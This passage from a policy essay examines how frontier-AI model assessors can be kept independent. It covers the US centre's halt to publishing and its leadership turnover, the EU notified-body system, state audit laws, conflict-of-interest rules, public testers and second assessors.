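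The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop and asked the White House to allow publication where possible. An executive order that month had directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, one of the two, can decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Keeping some of this secret makes sense because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to everything the centre tests.

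Its leadership has been unstable too. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. The Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot (2026), reported that the White House forced Burns out after four days. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been the centre's acting director since then.

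Recent work for a developer is a legitimate reason not to put someone in charge of testing its models. But if the Post's account is right, officials may have cared more about which developer Burns had worked for. A published rule that nobody may run the centre within a year of leaving any frontier developer would have disqualified Burns before he was offered the job, and would also disqualify someone from a company the White House liked.

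None of these reports shows that the White House has changed a finding. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, which is hard to reconcile with simple industry capture. The informal arrangement is a problem even if nobody abuses it, because outsiders can't check who is allowed to delay or rewrite a report.

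Representative Trahan has argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reports. CAISI is already part of a civilian department, but it stopped publishing. A legal duty to publish, a fixed term for the director and a written list of who may give the centre instructions would probably protect it more than its place in the government does. The duty to publish should also cover the rules the centre applies. Semafor reports that the administration told a handful of technology firms at a meeting that it would not release its framework for voluntary model reviews, so firms that were not there can't tell whether those that were will get better treatment.

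### One authority or many

The EU's system for notified bodies is harder for one government to control. A government that took over its own notifying authority would not control those of the other 26 member states, which could still object to its designations.

A certificate from a body in one member state is valid in all of them, so an applicant needs to find only one lenient authority. If each of the 27 authorities had a 5% chance of being lenient, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was lenient would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. With a single authority the chance would be 5%, but if that authority were lenient, every assessor would have gone through it.

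Good evidence, including the undercover test with the invented hip implant, shows that companies look for lenient assessors. There is much less evidence that assessors look for lenient authorities, so this risk is mostly inferred from the incentives. A frontier-model law could reduce it with joint assessments like those for medical devices. Assigning assessors to developers at random would also help. If one lenient authority had admitted two of the 20 bodies on the list, a developer free to choose would hire one of those two, but random assignment would give it only a 10% chance of getting one.

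For frontier models themselves, the EU doesn't have this protection, because a single institution, the Commission's AI Office, supervises them.

American states may provide the variety that the federal government lacks. In 2026 California passed a law for approving verification organizations, though it doesn't require developers to hire one, and Connecticut created a pilot for up to five. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues find that the law names no authority to approve them. If the federal government stopped approving critical assessors, California could continue. States also don't have to accept each other's approvals, as EU members do, so one lenient state would do less damage.

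### The argument over strict bans

The best argument for the contract-by-contract rule is that strict bans on ties could leave almost nobody to do the work. In the ten-firm example, the four untied firms would soon realise that the authority needed them, and they could raise their prices and take less care. New competitors would struggle to find staff who met the rules. The shortage of notified bodies for medical devices shows that this danger is real. A contracting officer could instead hire one of the tied firms, have someone else repeat the sensitive tests, and let a new firm gain experience on a small job.

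Defenders of the structural rule can answer that a law could ban consulting and shareholdings immediately and phase in the rules on past employment. A firm can end a consulting contract within months, but an employee who spent five years at OpenAI can't change that. Kalkar and colleagues also propose licensing assessors for particular kinds of work, so a small firm could qualify to test for biological risks even if it couldn't test for anything else. This answer depends on demand, however, because few firms will give up a profitable business for a licence that no developer has to use.

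The argument for the structural rule is that officials' discretion is least reliable when it matters most, namely when the expert is hard to replace and the developer is powerful. For example, an agency may want to introduce developer A's model by March, but the only available team hopes to work for A later. The contracting officer decides that the risk is manageable and hires the team with some safeguards. If this happens every year, the team will have assessed A five times after five years. Each decision was defensible, but nobody ever decided to make the team A's permanent assessor. If A also supplies much of the agency's software, the officer's superiors may not welcome a delay. Tech Policy Press argues that real enforcement is lacking if the only capable auditors work for the regulated companies.

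A licensing authority needs the experts too. If only four firms qualify, it will be tempted to interpret "independence" generously to admit a fifth, and it will hesitate to remove any of them. A bad licence also affects every later assessment by that firm, whereas a bad award affects only one contract. The authority's advantage is that it can decide before any particular launch is waiting on the decision, apply the same test to firms whichever developer they have ties to, and publish its reasons. It loses much of that advantage if the test is as vague as Article 31's, because nobody can then show that it treated two applicants differently.

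### Public testers and second assessors

Both kinds of official would find it easier to refuse a conflicted expert if the government had experts of its own. Stein and colleagues argue that public testers suit a concentrated industry because a public body with a few known companies to audit can plan its staffing years ahead. Private firms can expand and contract quickly, which is useful when there are many companies to audit. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market, and class nuclear power as highly concentrated, with an index of 1,500. Six AI developers with equal market shares would score about 1,670, and unequal shares would raise the figure.

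The US is far from having such a body. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If it hired 200 people, in line with Stein and colleagues' rough estimate, it would have $50,000 per person and nothing left for computing power. Their paper puts the salary of a nuclear cybersecurity analyst at $122,000. Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation, 20 times CAISI's whole budget.

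A larger centre would not solve the problem of political control, and Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. But a public team can be useful without doing all the testing. If it can do one urgent assessment competently, the contracting officer in the example can turn down the conflicted team.

The FRONTIER Act would require the assessor's report to go to the regulator and the developer at the same time. This works less well if the regulator is captured, since a centre that has stopped publishing could file a critical report away. The law could require a copy to go to a second recipient, such as a congressional watchdog or a state regulator. A stronger protection, listed among proposals against capture in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), is a legal right for assessors to publish critical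 findings. That right would need an exception for dangerous technical details, and someone other than the developer should decide what the exception covers.

Giving each developer two assessors would make it harder to influence the result through one person's job prospects or one firm's access. If the two disagreed, the regulator would know what to investigate. But two teams of six at each of six developers would require 72 evaluators, about twice METR's entire staff. Six was the size of METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. If only four firms qualified, each would have to cover three developers.

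Two assessors who trained together and worked for the same developers may also miss the same things. A second team could come from another field, such as banking security or aircraft safety. It would know less about language models at first, so it would need a longer assignment to become useful. Until there are enough people for two full teams everywhere, a second assessor could check only the findings that most affect whether a developer releases a model.
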